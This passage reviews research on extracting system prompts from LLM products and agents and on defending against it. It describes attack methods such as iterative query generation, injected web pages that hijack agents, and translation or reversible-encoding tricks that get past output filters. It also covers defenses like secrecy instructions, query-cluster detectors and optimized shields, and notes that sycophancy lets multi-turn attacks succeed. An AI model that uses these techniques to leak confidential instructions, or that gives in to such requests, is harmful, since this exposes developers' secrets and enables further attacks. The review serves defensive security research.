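Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, collected 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. A simple handwritten attack did steadily worse as the prompts became more complex. It also did worse when the product showed only its final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls.

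Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito found that length had almost no effect, but their prompts were much shorter. The new result doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the longer prompts also had more structure and, at the top two levels, could include defenses.

Li and colleagues built an attack called ExtraHerO for these conditions. It starts from a template of the usual parts of an agent's prompt, including a role, a workflow, tools and an output format. One language model writes a query, and another compares the answer with the current draft and lists the gaps to guide the next query. The attack first drafts the whole prompt this way, then works on one part at a time. It stops when the answers add few new words. If new words keep arriving but the list of gaps barely changes, it treats the answers as fabricated and starts a new line of questioning.

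They also show why counting shared words is a bad way to score the result. In their example, the real instruction tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarize them. One guess uses nearly the same sentence but tells the agent to refuse each step. Another gives the right task in different words and format.

The usual score for word overlap, ROUGE-L, doubles the number of words that the two texts share in order and divides by their combined length. Splitting "user's" into two words, the real instruction has 22 words and the refusal has 28, with 21 in common:

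$$\frac{2 \times 21}{22 + 28} = 84\%$$

The faithful paraphrase scores 27%. The refusal would also pass Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's approximate match, because it contains about 95% of the original in order.

Li and colleagues therefore prefer sentence similarity, which compares meaning, and a count of structural keywords, such as tool names, roles and domain terms. The table shows their average results for the 150 prompts, all running on GPT-4o. The last column gives the success rate of a later injection attack that used the extracted text.

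| Attack | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Sentence similarity | Structural keywords (%) | Later attack succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 18.3 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 54.0 |
| Asking the model to continue its prompt | 19.8 | 60.9 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| output2prompt | 2.9 | 41.0 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| PRSA | 8.7 | 62.6 | 4.8 | 52.7 |
| T-GPS, which refines a guess step by step | 9.1 | 58.5 | 10.4 | 70.7 |
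| ExtraHerO | 16.5 | 75.1 | 30.9 | 76.7 |

ExtraHerO scores highest of these on both meaning and keywords, but it still misses more than two thirds of the keywords on average. Output2prompt recovers almost none of them.

Recovered text can get a perfect keyword score and still contain invented material, because the score ignores additions. In one case, ExtraHerO recovered every keyword in a warehouse bot's prompt, including its three tools and the rule to check demand when stock falls below 10 units. But the recovered text also listed duties that the real prompt never mentions, such as quality control and regulatory compliance. A reader without the original couldn't tell which parts were real.

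To test agents, Li and colleagues placed their queries as visible text on a malicious web page. The agent read the page and typed its answer into a text field, where the attacker could collect it. Across six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers, ExtraHerO's sentence similarity ranged from 78 to 87. Its keyword score varied far more, from 4% on SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are very long, to 77% on MobileAgent. The older attacks usually recovered no keywords at all, although one of them reached a sentence similarity of 74 on MobileAgent. An attack can therefore reach a similarity in the 70s by working out little more than what kind of product it is targeting.

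GPT-4o is now an old model, and Li and colleagues did not try ExtraHerO on the models that kept their code secret in Serpa and colleagues' test. Older attacks did poorly on long prompts, and newer models may resist these attacks even better than those results suggest.

### Do extracted prompts help later attacks?

Li and colleagues tried to measure the harm by using each extracted prompt in an injection attack meant to make the chatbot print a set phrase. The attack worked 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO.

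Much of that increase may come from a change in the attack's wording rather than from the extraction. The first version bluntly told the model to ignore its instructions, while the second presented the phrase as an acknowledgment. Even with Output2prompt's text, which contained almost none of the right keywords, the success rate tripled to 40.7%. A fair comparison would keep the wording fixed and insert an unrelated prompt. ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS is also small, at nine prompts if the researchers attacked each of the 150 prompts once.

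In the agent tests, the extracted text contained the name of an action that would end the user's task, and a malicious web page instructed the agent to perform it. This worked less well on BrowserUse, an agent that controls a web browser, but the researchers used the leaked text to call its tool for opening a new tab and send it to a page designed to trap it.

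## Which defenses have been tested, and how well do they hold?

A developer who wants to keep a prompt secret can tell the model not to reveal it, block answers that contain it, watch for suspicious queries, or give the model its instructions in a different form. Some of these defenses stopped nearly every attack in the experiments that introduced them, but most of those experiments did not adapt the attacks to the defense. When researchers did adapt them, as they have for output filters, much of the protection disappeared.

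### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The simplest defense is a line in the system prompt that forbids the model to reveal it. This did little against PLeak's computed queries, which still recovered 90.6% of the prompts by substring match when Hui and colleagues tested it. Putting the prompt in quotation marks with extra formatting cut that to 48.5%, but they had not computed their queries on quoted prompts, so an attacker who did might recover more. Handwritten queries recovered far fewer prompts, 24.4% with the added line and 2.9% with the quotation marks.

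Among newer models, the effect of an instruction not to reveal the prompt varies widely. In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) added a one-sentence instruction of this kind to 30 application-style prompts and tested them with 59 attack queries from the Raccoon benchmark. A second language model judged whether each answer contained at least a paraphrase of the prompt. The instruction cut the queries' average success rate from 27% to 11% on GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 28% on GPT-5-mini, but only from 59% to 51% on GPT-4.1-mini.

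The agent studies seem to disagree about how much an instruction helps. Zheng and colleagues, who built JustAsk, hid known prompts in four models and measured how similar the extracted text was to the original. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt cut the average similarity by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though it rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A detailed instruction, which described the known kinds of attack and how to respond to each, cut the average by 18.4%, to 0.587. The test used standardized attack templates, so it doesn't show how well an agent that adapts to the defense would do.

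Li and colleagues, who built ExtraHerO, report that an instruction greatly weakened the attacks they tried. None of the attacks was designed to get past a defense. Their results on GPT-4o were:

| Attack | Keywords, no defense (%) | Keywords, with instruction (%) | Similarity, no defense | Similarity, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 13.4 | 2.7 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| Asking the model to continue its prompt | 24.9 | 14.8 | 62.5 | 47.4 |
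| output2prompt | 1.1 | 1.8 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| PRSA | 5.4 | 7.4 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| T-GPS | 19.8 | 12.8 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| ExtraHerO | 49.9 | 14.6 | 81.4 | 72.6 |

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of score. Averaged over the six attacks, the instruction cut the keyword score by more than half, from 19.1% to 9.0%. But it cut similarity by only about 7%, close to Zheng and colleagues' 6.0%. Similarity has little room to fall, because even a vague description of the product scores fairly high. The two studies used different prompts and attacks, so the close match could be a coincidence. Still, both results are consistent with such instructions protecting tool names and specific rules better than the product's general purpose.

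Output2prompt and PRSA did slightly better when the model was instructed not to reveal its prompt. Both work from answers to ordinary questions, which that instruction doesn't forbid.

The choice of score can't explain PLeak's result, since substring match requires the exact text. A likelier reason is that PLeak's queries don't have to read as requests, so the model may not recognize them as something to refuse. Some of the models in Hui and colleagues' offline tests also had no training in following instructions, so they were unlikely to obey an instruction to keep the prompt secret. In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) also found that how well a defense works depends on the model. Every model they tested leaked its prompt without a defense, but OpenAI's models resisted notably well with one.

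An instruction also has to hold up over a whole conversation. In *Prompt Leakage effect and mitigation strategies for multi-turn LLM Applications*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested 10 models with an attack that exploits sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. Continuing the attack over several turns raised its average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. They also measured seven defenses that need only black-box access, tried combinations of them, and trained an open model to resist. Jawad and Brunel cite the study as showing that one defense, marking off the instructions with XML tags (a common way to label parts of a text), increased leakage.

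A model can also refuse a direct request and then comply when the same request is presented as a formatting task. For *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 prompts containing secrets such as internal policies and identifiers for outside services. They kept the 46 that no model revealed when asked directly, then asked seven models for the same text in other formats. With one common configuration-file format, the leak rate ranged from 50% on IBM's Granite 4.0 to 96% on GPT-4.1-mini. Requests for symbol-based codes, such as Morse, succeeded much less often.

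These rates count any leak, including a fragment or paraphrase, so the attacker didn't necessarily recover the whole prompt 96% of the time. But they show that passing a test of direct requests is little evidence of resistance to other requests. This matters most for prompts that contain credentials, because a fragment may be all the attacker needs. Sahu and colleagues note that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications.

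Sahu and colleagues then had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt's confidentiality rule as a list of explicit constraints that override anything the user asks. For the same file format, the leak rate fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89% to 54% on LLaMA-3-8B. They did not adapt the requests to the rewritten prompts, though they had found that adding one word to a request could greatly change its success rate. They also don't report testing whether the rewritten prompts still did their original job.

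### Blocking answers that contain the prompt

An output filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions. In their study of handwritten queries, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the prompt. The success rate of their original attack fell to 0% on Vicuna-1.5-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the attack relied on the model repeating the prompt word for word.

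They then changed the attack so that the model altered its output in a way that the attacker could reverse. The filter no longer found five matching words in a row, and the attacker restored the text afterwards. Here are the percentages of prompts recovered by approximate match:

| Model | Unnatural Instructions | ShareGPT | Role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 34.8 | 24.4 | 46.4 |
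| Llama-2-chat-70B | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.0 |

The filter held on Alpaca-7B because that model couldn't reliably alter its output. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of alteration, and nearly all the successful attacks used the simpler one, since none of the three models could do the harder one well. They expect filters to become less effective as models improve, because a more capable model can alter its output in more ways.

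Hui and colleagues tested a gentler filter on the real applications from Poe. It deleted any sentence that matched one in the system prompt and returned the rest. They matched whole sentences because removing individual words would damage ordinary answers, which share many words with the prompt. PLeak again had the model alter its output, and it recovered 30% of the prompts exactly, down from 68% without the filter. The rival attacks, which did not have the model alter its output, recovered none exactly.

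An attacker may be able to get past a filter just by asking for the answer in another language. Jawad and Brunel found that a five-word filter cut the average query's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 59% to 3%, but the rate rose to 48% when they added a request to answer in a language such as Portuguese or French. On GPT-5-mini, 18% of answers got past the filter even without the language request. That model rarely quoted its prompt but often paraphrased it, and a filter that matches exact words can't catch a paraphrase.

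PromptKeeper checks for leaks by testing how likely the model was to produce an answer, rather than by matching words. If the result suggests a leak, it generates a new answer using a dummy prompt. Nayan, Ji and colleagues tested it against PLeak and a second automated attack on four open models in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). No more than 3% of prompts leaked, as measured by substring match. The operator needs access to the model's probabilities and control over how it generates answers, which developers who rent a model often lack.

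### Watching for related queries

Nayan and colleagues also built AdvGuard, which examines users' queries before they reach the model. It has no access to the system prompt or the model's answers, so it can detect behavior that resembles extraction but not whether the prompt leaked.

AdvGuard starts by scoring each query on its own with a version of DeBERTa trained on extraction attempts, and blocks the query if the score is above 0.8. Queries that pass go into a graph of the user's session. AdvGuard compares each new query with the earlier ones and links it to the most similar one, provided the two are similar enough. It sets that threshold using 10,000 harmless queries, so that unrelated questions usually stay unlinked. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request gradually builds up a large cluster $C$ of linked queries, which gets the score

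$$s_C = \sum_{(q_i, q_j) \in C} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of two linked queries. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores.

Harmless queries can also score high, since someone who spends an hour editing an essay sends many similar requests. AdvGuard therefore passes suspicious clusters to a small neural network that classifies them by how their links are arranged. The score doesn't capture this arrangement, because four links of 0.8 add up to 3.2 whether each query resembles the one before it or all of them resemble the first. The network learns from examples which arrangements tend to come from attacks. If it classifies a cluster as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

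In streams where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91.14% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. When the harmless queries came from ordinary multi-turn conversations, it caught all the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of the harmless queries. Attacks are probably much rarer in real products, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If one query in 1,000 is an attack and AdvGuard wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there are about ten false alarms for every real attack.

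Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard and several other defenses on four open models: GPT-2, Falcon3, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They attacked with PLeak and with LeakAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write extraction queries. The table shows the share of prompts leaked, measured by substring match, with the models listed from most to least resistant.

| Defense | PLeak | LeakAgent |
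|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Reminders before and after the user's message | 0.48–0.91 | 0.37–0.95 |
| Output filter | 0.09–0.29 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.14 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.09 |

AdvGuard does about as well here as PromptKeeper and Prompt Obfuscation, which rewrites the system prompt into a hard-to-read form with the same effect. AdvGuard has the advantage of needing only the user's queries. The two attacks could change their queries after a refusal, but Nayan and colleagues used them as released, without redesigning them to fool the detector.

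AdvGuard doesn't cover attackers who spread their queries over several accounts or sessions. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading queries out would make an attack slower and more expensive, which is plausible but untested. AdvGuard also can't detect instructions that reach the model through a web page or document, the route Li and colleagues used against agents. It was tested only on English queries, even though translation requests are among the oldest ways to extract a prompt.

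Short attacks may be the most serious gap. AdvGuard doesn't analyze a cluster until it contains 30 queries, and JustAsk needed only one request for most of its targets. Against attacks this short, AdvGuard has only the classifier that scores each query on its own. That classifier caught at least 95% of attack queries in one test, but in another it caught 69% and wrongly flagged up to 18.3% of harmless queries.

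### Changing the prompt or the model

Jawad and Brunel's defense, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), adds a block of protective text called a shield to the end of the prompt. This is still an instruction, but a language model searches for wording that works. If $P$ is the prompt and $S$ the shield, the search tries to solve

$$\min_S L(P \oplus S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(P \oplus S) \geq 0.9$$

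where $L$ measures leakage and $U$ measures how well the product still does its job. The model proposes five shields, receives their scores, and writes five more based on the best so far, for up to ten rounds. A developer can do all this through an ordinary API and then use the finished shield at almost no extra cost.

To measure leakage, PSM sends 50 attack queries and works out the share $r_a$ of the prompt's tokens that each answer reproduces in order. It combines them as

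$$L = \frac{1}{10} \log \sum_{a} e^{10\, r_a}$$

which depends mostly on the worst leak but gives some credit for reducing the others. Jawad and Brunel give 0.65 as an example of a leakage score low enough to end the search. That is a loose target. If 49 of the queries recovered nothing, the last could recover 64% of the prompt and the score would still be below 0.65.

The shields did much better than this in testing. Against 59 Raccoon queries that the search had not used, they cut the average query's success rate on application-style prompts from 59% to 5% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 42% to 8% on GPT-5-mini. Requests for another language barely changed these results. In the worst case, a set of polite requests to GPT-5-mini still worked 13% of the time.

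Those figures are averages over queries, but an attacker can send all 59 and needs only one to work, so the share of prompts at risk could be much higher than 5% or 8%. The attack queries were also fixed in advance. An attacker could run the same kind of search against a finished shield, and Jawad and Brunel say that protection against new kinds of attack is not guaranteed.

PSM appears to do little harm to a product's answers, though the measure is crude. Jawad and Brunel compared the answers with reference answers written by GPT-4o, and products with the shield scored between 99.7% and 114.8% of what they scored without it. A shield is unlikely to make answers 15% better, so the score probably reflects changes in style as well as quality.

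Other defenses replace the readable prompt. Jawad and Brunel describe ProxyPrompt as a substitute for the prompt in the numerical form that the model processes internally. The developer adjusts these numbers until the product responds to normal queries as before, while anything an attacker extracts is meaningless. According to Nayan and colleagues, SysVec encodes the instructions as vectors inside the model. Both defenses require access to the model's internals, which most developers who use a closed model through an API don't have. Both also preserve the product's behavior, so an attacker can still try to infer the instructions from ordinary answers, as output2prompt and PRSA do.

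Companies that train models can also teach them to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 framework by Wallace and colleagues that ranks system instructions above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools. A model that has learned this ranking well should follow a secrecy instruction even when a user asks for the prompt. Better training in this ranking, or training specifically against extraction requests, could explain why the newest models from the largest companies kept their codes secret in Serpa and colleagues' test while slightly older ones leaked them. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.
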